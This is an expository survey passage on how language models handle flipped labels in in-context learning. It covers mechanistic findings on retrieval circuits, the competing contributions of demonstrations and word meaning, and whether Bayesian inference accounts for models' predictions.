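The tests so far show which label a model gives, but not how it arrives at that label. If flipped labels leave a model undecided, it may have partly abandoned the old mapping, or it may compute both mappings in full so that they cancel. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from inside the network in addition to R and P, the parts of the margin that follow the demonstrations and word meaning respectively. Gao and Gao looked for separate processes behind R and P by tracing how three small open models get from the demonstrations to an answer.

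### Heads, the residual stream and patching

Each layer of a transformer adds to every token's representation, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, researchers can split the final answer into contributions from individual parts of the network.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a key, which works like an address, and a value, which is the content stored there. At the current token, the head forms a search vector, compares it with all the keys, and takes in mostly the values whose keys match best. An MLP transforms each token's representation without drawing on other tokens.

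Activation patching, the method used in Tao and colleagues' "cat" and "dog" experiment, tests what one part of a network contributes to the answer. The researcher copies that part's output from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt, then measures how much the answer changes. Ablation is a simpler test in which the researcher removes the part's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average output.

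### From a labelled sentence to an answer

The three models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. Suppose a prompt labels negative reviews such as "Subpar acting." as "foo" and positive reviews such as "Beautiful film." as "bar", then ends with the query "Amazing."

In the middle layers, about twenty heads attend from each label back to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the label's representation. The representation of "bar" then encodes both the word itself and the favourable class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, other heads supply the class of "Amazing.", which is also favourable. About ninety upper-layer heads, which the paper calls readers, compare this class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the matching label, "bar". The last layers turn the readers' output into a prediction.

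Gao and Gao used two swaps to show that the values store a demonstration's label and the keys store its sentence's class. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt moved Qwen's margin 7.18 nats towards the other label. Patching only the values that the eight most selective readers take from the label tokens moved it 2.16 nats in the same direction, while patching the keys moved it 0.56 nats the other way. In the second swap, they kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching the keys in nine upper layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

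This procedure would work equally well with flipped labels. If "Positive" follows hostile reviews, the middle-layer heads can store it with the hostile class just as they would store "foo", and the lookup then works as it would for any other set of pairs. This is why Gao and Gao describe in-context learning in this setting as retrieval.

The lookup works only for classes that the model already represents. When the correct label depended on the parity of a word, its third letter or a rule about digits, the models never formed a usable key, no matter how many demonstrations they were given. Adding the missing class information to the representations by hand raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. This may help explain why models learn new names for familiar classes so much more easily than they learn a new distinction.

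No single head is essential. Removing any one reader head lowered Qwen's margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers hardly changed it. The reason seems to be that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

### A gate and a correction for recency

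The lookup is weaker when the prompt has few demonstrations. The model gave the right label for only about a fifth of prompts with one demonstration of each class, 60–80% of prompts with two, and 96% of prompts with six. Gao and Gao trace the change to a signal that depends on whether any label has appeared twice.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing to copy. In that case, the reader heads attend to the first token of the prompt. In Qwen, sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels. Their signal reaches the end of the prompt, where it shifts the reader heads' attention from the first token to the labels. Adding this signal artificially to a prompt with no repeated labels raised the margin without any change to the demonstrations.

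This gate is only partly understood. Blocking the signal from reaching the readers' search vectors removed a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer, and the rest of the effect came through routes the study didn't identify. The gate also varies between models. When no label repeated, Llama still gave one of the demonstrated labels 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. The gate probably doesn't determine which mapping the model uses in a flipped-label test, because default and flipped prompts repeat their labels equally often.

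Another group, about two dozen heads, suppresses the label that appeared last, which cancels the reader heads' bias toward recent labels. Removing this group nearly tripled Qwen's average margin but biased the model toward whichever label came last.

### A fixed budget of attention

Kossen and colleagues found that predictions under flipped labels level off as demonstrations accumulate, and the way readers divide their attention may be part of the reason. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the share of attention *m* that a reader gives to labels whose class matches the query. With its constants combined, it is

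*m* = *n*e^*L* / (*n*e^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *c*)

where *N* is the number of demonstrations, *n* is the number that match, *L* is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and *c* is the pull of everything else in the prompt, including the first token.

Fitted on twelve demonstrations, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share of attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. It predicts that more matching demonstrations will attract more attention, but at eighteen demonstrations it overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads. One reader head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Each head seems to give matching labels a nearly fixed share of its attention, so each label gets less as demonstrations are added.

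If this continues in longer prompts, additional demonstrations with flipped labels would stop adding evidence for the new mapping. A model could then keep some of its prior without any special resistance to that mapping. This is an extrapolation, since the study measured attention only up to eighteen demonstrations and never used flipped labels at that length.

### Word meaning pulls separately

To bring in word meaning, Gao and Gao used twelve-demonstration prompts on four familiar distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad events. They wrote each prompt with arbitrary labels, with the ordinary words for the classes, and with those words exchanged. In terms of R and P, the last two versions give

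default margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

R was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P about 2.2 to 2.7 across the three models. In Qwen they were 2.87 and 2.52, so the margin was about 5.4 with default labels and 0.35 with flipped labels. The demonstrations still had a strong effect under flipped labels, but word meaning nearly cancelled it. A similar near-tie would also explain why the Llama model that Krishna Kumar tested split its answers almost evenly on film reviews.

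The lookup circuit accounts for R, but it involves more heads for ordinary words than for arbitrary labels. The heads first identified with "foo" and "bar" preserved only a quarter to a half of R. After a further search, Gao and Gao found a set of 189 heads in Qwen, about a sixth of the total, that preserved nearly all of R when the output of every other head was replaced at the end of the prompt. A random set of the same size preserved none of it.

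They locate P largely outside this circuit. The clearest evidence that R and P are separate processes comes from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, where R was 7.30 nats and P was 6.75. Removing a group of middle and upper-layer heads outside the circuit raised P by 4.93 nats and lowered R by only 0.27. The flipped margin would then fall from +0.55 to −4.65, so the model would confidently give the old label after the same demonstrations. These heads had been suppressing the old mapping, which the network was computing much more strongly than its answers suggested.

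The source of P is less certain. As evidence that it lies outside the circuit, the paper reports that removing most of the MLPs reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. However, the margin with ordinary labels was much larger before the removal. If both figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose margins on these prompts were 5.40 and 1.62, the removal cut each margin by about 70%. The MLPs would then matter about as much for arbitrary labels as for ordinary ones, even though arbitrary labels have no relevant meaning.

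P also depends on some of the circuit's heads. In the instruction-tuned model, keeping only the circuit's 189 heads left P intact, but keeping a random set of the same size removed 5.98 of its 6.75 nats. Both mappings need the query's class, which some of the circuit's heads supply. They therefore probably share their early steps and diverge when the model turns the class into a word, either the one paired with that class in the prompt or the one that ordinarily names it.

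### Larger models outweigh the prior

Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow flipped labels more. This also holds within the Qwen3 family, because R grows faster than P as model size increases. The table gives Gao and Gao's measurements for the four base models, along with the combined effect of the heads that suppress word meaning.

| In nats, except the ratio | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
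|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (follows the demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (follows word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| P/R | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Flipped margin (R − P) | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Summed effect of heads that hold P down | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

The prior P more than doubles in these larger models, but the ratio P/R falls because R grows by a larger factor. The models therefore retain the old mapping but outweigh it.

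The difference between the default and flipped margins is always twice P, so it widened from 2.2 nats to 5.7. At 8 billion weights, the flipped margin corresponds to a probability of about 0.74 for the demonstrated label against the other label, and the default margin to more than 0.99.

Most of the rise in the flipped margin comes between 4B and 8B, where R grew by 1.03 nats and P by only 0.33. If P levelled off in larger models while R kept growing, flipped labels would become easy to follow even though the prior remained. One comparison between two models is not enough to establish this trend.

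The last row of the table may explain the whole series. Larger models have more heads that suppress word meaning, and Gao and Gao single these out because their total effect rises with the flipped margin. If we simply add that effect back to P, the flipped margin without these heads would be about −1.8 nats at 0.6B and −3.0 at 8B, so the larger model would follow flipped labels less than the smaller one.

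That sum is only a rough guide, though, because it adds up the effects of removing heads one at a time, and the paper's own tests show that removing heads together can have quite different effects. The readers' total effect also rises at every step, and with four models, two quantities can easily rise together. Both groups probably contribute.

Instruction tuning barely changed the balance between R and P in Qwen3-4B. It multiplied both by about two and a half, and P/R rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Earlier studies had found that instruction tuning strengthens the prior relative to the demonstrations. The shift here was in the same direction but small, and the flipped margin still rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.55 nats.

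### When the copied labels are false

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had earlier found heads much like the readers but judged them differently. Their paper, *Overthinking the Truth*, examined why models reproduce errors in their prompts. They tested 11 older models, from 410 million to 20 billion weights, on 14 classification datasets. In their main condition they rearranged the labels consistently, which on a two-label task means flipping them.

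The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the representations at each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations had correct or rearranged labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It then kept rising with correct labels but fell with rearranged ones. On all but one dataset, GPT-J given rearranged labels scored better against the true labels if it stopped after layer 16 than if it ran to the end.

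The early answers seem to come from word meaning. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with A and B on film reviews, stopping early was no longer more accurate than guessing. So with ordinary words, the model had a version of the old answer before the demonstrations changed it. Liu found a similar order in Llama-3.2-1B with eight identical labels, where the correct answer was readable in the middle layers but lost in the upper ones.

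To find the attention heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query. They chose five in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Removing these five closed the accuracy gap between correct and rearranged labels by an average of 38.9% on the other 14 datasets, with little loss when the labels were correct. The heads also raised the scores of the labels they attended to, so they were evidently copying those labels.

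The paper calls them "false induction heads". An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. The word "false" fits only if the user wants the true label. In a test of whether a model can adopt a flipped mapping, the same heads follow the demonstrations, as the test requires. They find examples of the query's class and copy their labels, and Gao and Gao describe their readers the same way.

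The split between R and P suggests why removing such heads did so little harm when the labels were correct. If an intervention halved R in Qwen3-4B but left P alone, the default margin would drop from 5.4 to about 4.0 nats, which would change few answers. The flipped margin would drop from 0.35 to −1.1 nats, which would bring back the old label. A head can therefore look harmful because the experiment removes it only when word meaning already gives the right answer.

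The pattern was stronger in some models than in others. Removing all the attention heads in GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy with rearranged labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, but the same intervention barely changed GPT-NeoX's accuracy, at 44.4% compared with 45.2%. The two studies also differ on timing. In GPT-J, the old answer was already readable in the middle layers, while Gao and Gao conclude that word meaning enters mainly in the late ones. The models are different, and word meaning may contribute at several depths.

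A network can also represent two mappings at once when the conflict isn't about word meaning. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights several examples of an unnamed arithmetic operation, with one example following a different operation. Simple classifiers trained on the models' representations detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but a strong preference for one answer appeared only near the end of the network. Of the wrong answers that the odd example caused in Qwen3-4B, 81% followed that example's operation. Such classifiers can detect information that the network never uses, but these errors show that the odd example's operation did affect the output.

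### Recognition heads and learning heads

Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning one suggests another way to divide the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* looks for a separate set of heads behind each ability, in models with 3 to 34 billion weights and prompts with eight demonstrations. A head scores high on recognition if its output points strongly towards the label words as a group, and high on learning if its output favours the correct label over the others.

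Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the demonstrated labels from almost 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the models still usually answered with a demonstrated label but more often gave the wrong one.

Changing the prompts showed the same division between recognition heads and learning heads. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no usable mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. When they kept the texts but replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the learning heads had as much effect as before, while removing the recognition heads found with the ordinary labels had much less.

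This is good evidence that models can lose one ability and keep most of the other, but weaker evidence that the learning heads acquire a new mapping. With default labels, R and P favour the same word, so a head that promotes the correct label could be using the demonstrations or the word's meaning. The learning heads also attend mostly to the query, while the recognition heads attend to the demonstrated labels. Some learning heads may therefore supply the query's class, as certain heads do in Gao and Gao's circuit, and both mappings need that information. The paper's main experiments don't include flipped labels, which would help to separate these possibilities because a head that conveys word meaning would then promote the wrong answer.

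*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) similarly distinguishes the type of task from the specific pairs, in nine models with up to 13 billion weights. Patching activations between prompts transferred the type of answer (such as a food instead of a sport) every time, but transferred a particular pair (such as Tim with basketball) only 62% of the time.

Kim found that when a model failed to use the demonstrated pair, it never gave the prior's answer, and 72.7% of the time it copied from a recent demonstration. Kim concludes that prior knowledge interferes by misdirecting attention. This explanation conflicts with the idea that the prior competes with the demonstrations over the final answer.

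The two accounts may apply to different tasks. When there are many possible answers, the prior can weaken the correct answer even if the model doesn't choose the one the prior favours. With two flipped labels, error counts can't distinguish the explanations, because the wrong answer is always both the old label and a word that appeared recently in the prompt. Gao and Gao's intervention is more informative in that setting because it strengthened the influence of word meaning while leaving the effect of the demonstrations nearly unchanged, which is hard to explain by misdirected attention alone.

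### Larger models and longer lists of answers

Gao and Gao's account of flipped labels covers models with up to 8 billion weights, using short sentences, two classes at a time and twelve demonstrations. It doesn't show what the largest current models do, or how a model handles four news topics with rotated labels. R and P are averages over 96 pairs of prompts per model. Even in models of this size, the circuit includes many heads, and which heads belong to it changes with the labels.

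Parts of the mechanism appear in larger networks. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, described a simpler version of the lookup in models up to Llama 3 70B, using datasets with up to six labels. Each label's representation stores the content of the text before it, and later heads find the labels whose stored content resembles the query. When they replaced a correct label with a wrong one, almost the same number of heads attended from the label to that text. So the storage step seems to run whether or not the label fits the text, which a flipped mapping requires. They also found other routes to the answer that work in parallel, so the lookup is unlikely to be the whole mechanism in models of that size.

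An experiment on ordering suggests that larger models may separate old and new mappings more cleanly. *Context Is King* (2026) compares prompts that impose a new order on familiar items with prompts that keep the usual order. In both, the model has to say which item comes next. The researchers patched the representation of one item into both kinds of prompt. Gemma-31B's answer then followed the new order in the first kind and the usual order in the second every time, while guessing would succeed about one time in seven. Only the larger models, with 12 to 31 billion parameters, gave such clean results. In models with 2 to 9 billion, the patch worked only in early layers, and often in only one of the two kinds of prompt.

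The larger models must have carried forward the item's identity and then applied whichever order the prompt set. That is closer to replacing a mapping than anything in the flipped-label results, and it involves more than two possible answers. But the experiment counts answers without measuring the margins between them. Gemma-31B could choose correctly every time while the usual order still reduced its confidence, as word meaning does in the Qwen models.

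## Do the results fit the view that in-context learning is Bayesian inference?

The circuit that Gao and Gao traced and a Bayesian account could both be correct descriptions of the same network, since the circuit describes its parts and the Bayesian account describes its predictions. People who call in-context learning Bayesian usually mean only that a model predicts as an ideal reasoner would, starting with beliefs about which tasks are likely and revising them with each demonstration. For such a reasoner, flipped labels are unexpected evidence, and their effect depends on how unlikely the reasoner thought they were.

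### Averaging over hidden tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography keeps to biographical facts from one sentence to the next, so a model has to infer early on what kind of text it is processing to predict the words well. They call this hidden property a latent concept. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model uses the same inference to predict "Polish".

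In a classification prompt, the latent concept is the task. The model's prediction is an average over tasks:

P(*y* | demonstrations, *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, task) × P(task | demonstrations)

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) × P(demonstrations | task)

The prior, P(task), comes from pretraining. The likelihood, P(demonstrations | task), is the probability that the task would have produced the demonstrations. Each task's weight is its prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

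On the Bayesian view, all in-context learning is reweighting, because demonstrations never add a task to those the model already has. But there is no built-in limit to how far the weights can shift. If the flipped task fits each demonstration better than the other tasks do, its advantage multiplies with every demonstration, until it has nearly all the weight and the model answers as if it had never learned the old mapping.

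Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for documents generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a word from each. As examples accumulate, the model's top answer becomes the correct one for the prompt's task, though the theorem doesn't cover the model's confidence in that answer. The theorem requires the task to have some prior weight and the examples to distinguish it from other tasks by enough to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because few documents string unrelated examples together.

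They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed, as the theory predicts for tasks given no weight in the prior.

It is harder to say which tasks have no prior weight in a real language model. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining operations it knows, such as copying or reordering. A model that had learned sentiment and "say the opposite" separately could then give some weight to flipped sentiment without having seen it. The Bayesian account rules out fewer results as the prior includes more such combinations.

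The theory also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, so it has no term for model size. In the experiments, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy, while a 4-layer one reached 60%. The smaller transformer had also fitted its training data less well, so the difference doesn't contradict the theory. But the theory alone can't explain why larger models follow flipped labels more.

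### One chance in a million

A hypothetical example shows how a mapping that is unlikely at first can become the most probable. Suppose a learner considers three possible tasks for labelled film reviews. Reviews get their usual label 95% of the time under the default task, the opposite label 95% of the time under the flipped task, and a label chosen by coin toss under the random task.

| Task | Prior | Probability of each flipped label |
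|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Flipped | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

Every flipped demonstration multiplies each task's weight by the number in the last column. The ratio of the random task's weight to the default task's therefore grows tenfold with each demonstration, and the ratio of the flipped task's weight to the random task's grows by a factor of 1.9.

| Flipped demonstrations | Weight of default | Weight of random | Weight of flipped | Probability of the flipped label for the next query |
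|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.000 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.603 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.95 |

"Random" overtakes "default" in weight after two demonstrations, and "flipped" overtakes "random" after fifteen. By thirty, the learner is as confident in the flipped mapping as it would have been in the default one. It reaches this point by changing only the weights it gives these three hypotheses.

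A smaller prior on the flipped task delays this but doesn't prevent it. Dividing that prior by ten delays it by only three or four demonstrations. If the prior is exactly zero, the random task ends up with most of the posterior weight, and the probability stays at about one half no matter how many demonstrations are added.

### Falls to chance

Several models' accuracy has fallen only to chance with flipped demonstrations, including GPT-3's with 32 in Wei and colleagues' tests and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's with eight in Krishna Kumar's. The learner in the example is in a similar position from about four demonstrations to about ten, when it has given up the default mapping but not yet adopted the flipped one. Eight demonstrations may have been too few for Llama to adopt it. For the random task to still be more probable than the flipped one after 32, the prior on the flipped task would have to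 be below about one in 80 billion. GPT-3's prior may be that low, though the model also couldn't do some of the tasks in the first place.

However, a learner that gives the flipped label a probability of one half need not be 50% accurate. If it always gave its most probable label, it would follow the old mapping through the fourth demonstration and the new one from the fifth, when the flipped label's probability reaches 0.5007. Its accuracy would jump from one extreme to the other without stopping at chance. Real models also favour common words and recent labels, and these small biases can determine the answer when the two mappings are nearly tied. The Bayesian account therefore has to include these biases to explain why accuracy falls to chance.

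The same distinction helps explain the results with random labels. After eight default labels and eight flipped ones, the learner gives the random task about 6,000 times the weight of the default task, yet it still assigns the default label a slightly higher probability for every review. It therefore stays accurate but loses nearly all its confidence. Some of Kossen and colleagues' Falcon models behaved similarly, though less extremely.

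Gao and Gao's measurements suggest that Qwen3-4B's predictions were near chance under flipped labels because the demonstrations and word meaning pushed them strongly in opposite directions. These opposing effects would be absent in a learner that had mostly inferred that the labels were random. A Bayesian description of the predictions doesn't imply a particular mechanism, but the measurements don't support the idea that Qwen3-4B treats the labels as random.

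### When tasks form a continuum

The example has a fixed list of three tasks. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) study a learner whose possible tasks form a continuum. Each task is a set of numbers *w* that converts an input into a numerical label. The pretraining tasks form clusters, and within each cluster the values of *w* follow a bell curve around a centre.

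Demonstrations then have two effects. They change the weight of each cluster, as in the three-task example, and they move each cluster's centre towards the value that fits the data. Suppose a cluster is centred on *w* = 1, the demonstrations come from *w* = −1, and the prior counts for as much as ten demonstrations. After *N* demonstrations the centre is at

(10 − *N*) / (10 + *N*)

It reaches zero after 10 demonstrations and −0.8 after 90. The old value leaves a trace at every finite *N*, but a shrinking one.

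Lin and Lee show that reweighting dominates when there are few demonstrations, so the learner retrieves a familiar task, and that shifting dominates when there are many. On this account, Pan and colleagues' task recognition and task learning are two phases of one calculation. Wrongly labelled demonstrations should therefore help at first, by identifying the familiar task, and do harm later, once the learner starts to fit the wrong labels. Lin and Lee report this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and explain that earlier studies used too few examples to see it.

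A bell-curve prior gives every value of *w* some weight, however small, so requiring a non-zero prior excludes almost nothing within such a family. The learner can therefore end up with a mapping that never occurred in pretraining. Mathematically, it has only updated a prior, but anyone who saw only its predictions would say that it had learned the mapping from the prompt.

### How many demonstrations reverse the answer?

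*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reduces the Bayesian account to a curve that researchers can fit to a real model. It compares just two hypotheses, here the flipped mapping and everything else. After *N* consistent demonstrations, the log-odds in favour of the flipped mapping are

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The constant *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds, which is negative for an unlikely mapping. The strength of the evidence depends on γ, and α discounts it as demonstrations accumulate. The answer reverses where the log-odds cross zero, at

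*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The discount can greatly delay the crossover. If *b* is −6 and γ is 1, the crossover comes after 6 demonstrations with no discount, 36 with α = 0.5, and about 390 with α = 0.7.

In a standard Bayesian calculation, α would be zero. If the labels are independent once the task is known, the hundredth flipped label multiplies the odds by as much as the first. The paper adds the discount to match earlier measurements of language models, in which the excess loss on the *n*th example shrinks roughly as *A*/*n*^α. Summing these losses over *N* examples gives about *A*/(1−α) × *N*^(1−α), which is the evidence term in the formula. So α describes how language models behave and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. A reasoner might discount evidence this way if it treated the demonstrations as partly redundant, but that would be a further assumption about the data.

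In the flipped-label test on financial news, the researchers averaged the probability of the flipped label over 100 random prompts for each number of demonstrations. They repeated this while steering the model, by adding a vector to its internal representations that pushed it towards or away from the flipped mapping. Steering adds another term to the formula, and this term is zero for an unsteered model. The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities. A very low prior on flipped labels would also explain why this task took so many more demonstrations than the persona tasks.

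The fit is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out data came from new steering strengths at prompt lengths the fit had already covered, so the test didn't measure whether results from short prompts predict those from long ones. A high correlation also shows only that the predicted and measured values rise and fall together. The formula could overstate the final probability throughout and still have a high correlation.

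For any α below 1, the evidence term grows without limit, so the formula predicts no permanent plateau. This conflicts with the lasting gap that Kossen and colleagues inferred, though with a large discount, the growth could be slow enough to look like a plateau in their short prompts. If α were 0.8, doubling the number of demonstrations would strengthen the evidence by only 15%.

The formula also leaves out the random task, so its curve passes straight through one half, while the three-task learner stays at one half for several demonstrations. Testing the model on a two-label task after each added demonstration should show which of the two describes it better.

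### Feeding a model its own coin tosses

A Bayesian reasoner's predictions must be consistent with each other, and a good fit to one curve doesn't show that a model's predictions are. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a test of this consistency that hardly depends on the prior.

The test is for data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, predictions that treat a sequence as exchangeable are equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. They must also have the martingale property:

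P(next outcome | data) = P(outcome *k* steps later | data)

The researcher lets the model extend the data with outcomes it generates itself. These outcomes contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions.

For example, a Bayesian who initially considered all biases of a coin equally likely and has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 7/10. An imagined head would raise this to 8/11, and an imagined tail would lower it to 7/11. The Bayesian expects heads with probability 7/10, so the average updated estimate is (7/10 × 8/11) + (3/10 × 7/11), which is again 7/10.

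Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses and asked for 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected under Bayesian inference, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Models fell outside the range more often when they generated 100 more tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior when given numbers drawn from a bell curve. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

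Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. An odd prior can't easily explain their results, because with 50 tosses the choice of prior makes little difference. In one case they compared two quite different priors, and the expected ranges differed by only about 0.0001.

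Long continuations are weaker evidence than short ones, as Falck and colleagues recognise. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step will make at least one in about 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Occasional errors could therefore explain much of the coin-toss result, but they are less likely to explain the clear departures in shorter continuations with bell-curve data.

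The larger difficulty is that the test rejects a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion suggests. Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities always gives a joint probability for the sequence, and failing the test shows that this joint probability isn't exchangeable. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin would also fail, because their predictions for distant tosses would drift back towards the prior. Xie and colleagues don't treat prompts as exchangeable either. In their model, demonstrations are dependent under the pretraining distribution, which is why their proof is difficult.

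### Later demonstrations count more

Kossen and colleagues tested the effect of order directly by changing the label mapping partway through the prompt, using film reviews and other classification tasks. Some prompts had *N* default demonstrations followed by *N* flipped ones, others had the reverse order, and others alternated. By the end, each prompt contained equal numbers of default and flipped demonstrations, so a learner that treated all the evidence equally would make the same predictions in every case.

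In almost all the tasks and models tested, predictions differed significantly with the order of the mappings, favouring whichever came last. The predictions began to shift as soon as the labels changed. This effect differs from the known tendency to repeat recent label words, because both words keep appearing and only their pairing with the reviews changes.

A Bayesian who is sure that one task governs the whole prompt would be wrong to trust recent demonstrations more than earlier ones. But text often changes subject, so a Bayesian who had learned from text might allow for a change of task, and should then trust recent demonstrations more.

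Allowing for a change of task within the prompt would also explain a plateau. Suppose that in the earlier three-task example, there is a 5% chance before each item that the task is redrawn from the original prior. After many flipped demonstrations, the learner is nearly sure that the flipped mapping has applied so far, but the next query might belong to a new task, which would almost certainly be the default one. Its probability for the flipped label therefore levels off at about 0.90. With default labels the corresponding figure is 0.95, because a new task would probably use the same mapping. The prior thus continues to affect predictions however long the prompt is, even though the learner follows Bayes' rule at every step.

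So order effects and a lasting gap in confidence refute the simple Bayesian account, in which one task applies throughout and each demonstration counts equally, but they don't refute every Bayesian account. In a version where the task can change, the rate of change that explains a model's preference for recent demonstrations should also explain where its confidence levels off. Researchers could test this by measuring both in the same model.

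Order can also matter for less rational reasons. Xie and colleagues gave one of their small transformers the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, and its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. They had trained it on documents generated exactly as the theory assumes, so the variation probably includes a good deal of approximation error.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, concede that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. They argue that the useful question is how much prediction accuracy those effects cost. If a Bayesian reference ignores order, the average extra loss of a model that reads one random ordering splits into two parts:

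loss from one ordering = loss after averaging over orderings + cost of not averaging

Suppose the Bayesian probability of a label is 0.7, and a model gives 0.9 for one ordering of the demonstrations and 0.5 for the other. The average is 0.7, so the first part is zero. But each prediction is off by 0.2, which adds about 0.12 nats to the expected log loss on average.

Chlon and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models read a random series of symbols and predict the next one. After 256 symbols, the 7B model's extra loss was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four (a bit is 0.69 nats). They calculated these figures after mixing 1% uniform guessing into the model's predictions. The 14B model did better still.

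With so much data, nearly all sensible methods make similar predictions, as the paper points out, so the informative comparisons use few examples. After four symbols from a set of four, the 7B model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. Raw frequencies give zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, while the model gave it some. But frequencies computed after adding one to every count matched the model about as well as the Bayesian predictions did. Adding one is itself Bayesian inference with a slightly different prior, so the data can't show whether the model is reasoning about probabilities or just counting symbols and smoothing the counts.

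How much order hurts prediction also varies with the task. On questions that came with several passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of these experiments used demonstrations that contradict a strong word meaning. When Kossen and colleagues switched the mapping midway, the order determined which mapping the predictions favoured, so averaging over orders would have hidden the effect being studied. Chlon and colleagues limit averaging to cases where order is irrelevant to the task. Order is irrelevant when all the labels in a prompt are flipped, but a user still sees the answer to one ordering, not the average.

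Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Drift to Coherence* that Falck and colleagues' tasks are artificial. They instead had Llama-3.1-8B answer a commonsense multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they began the prompt with five answers the model had given independently.

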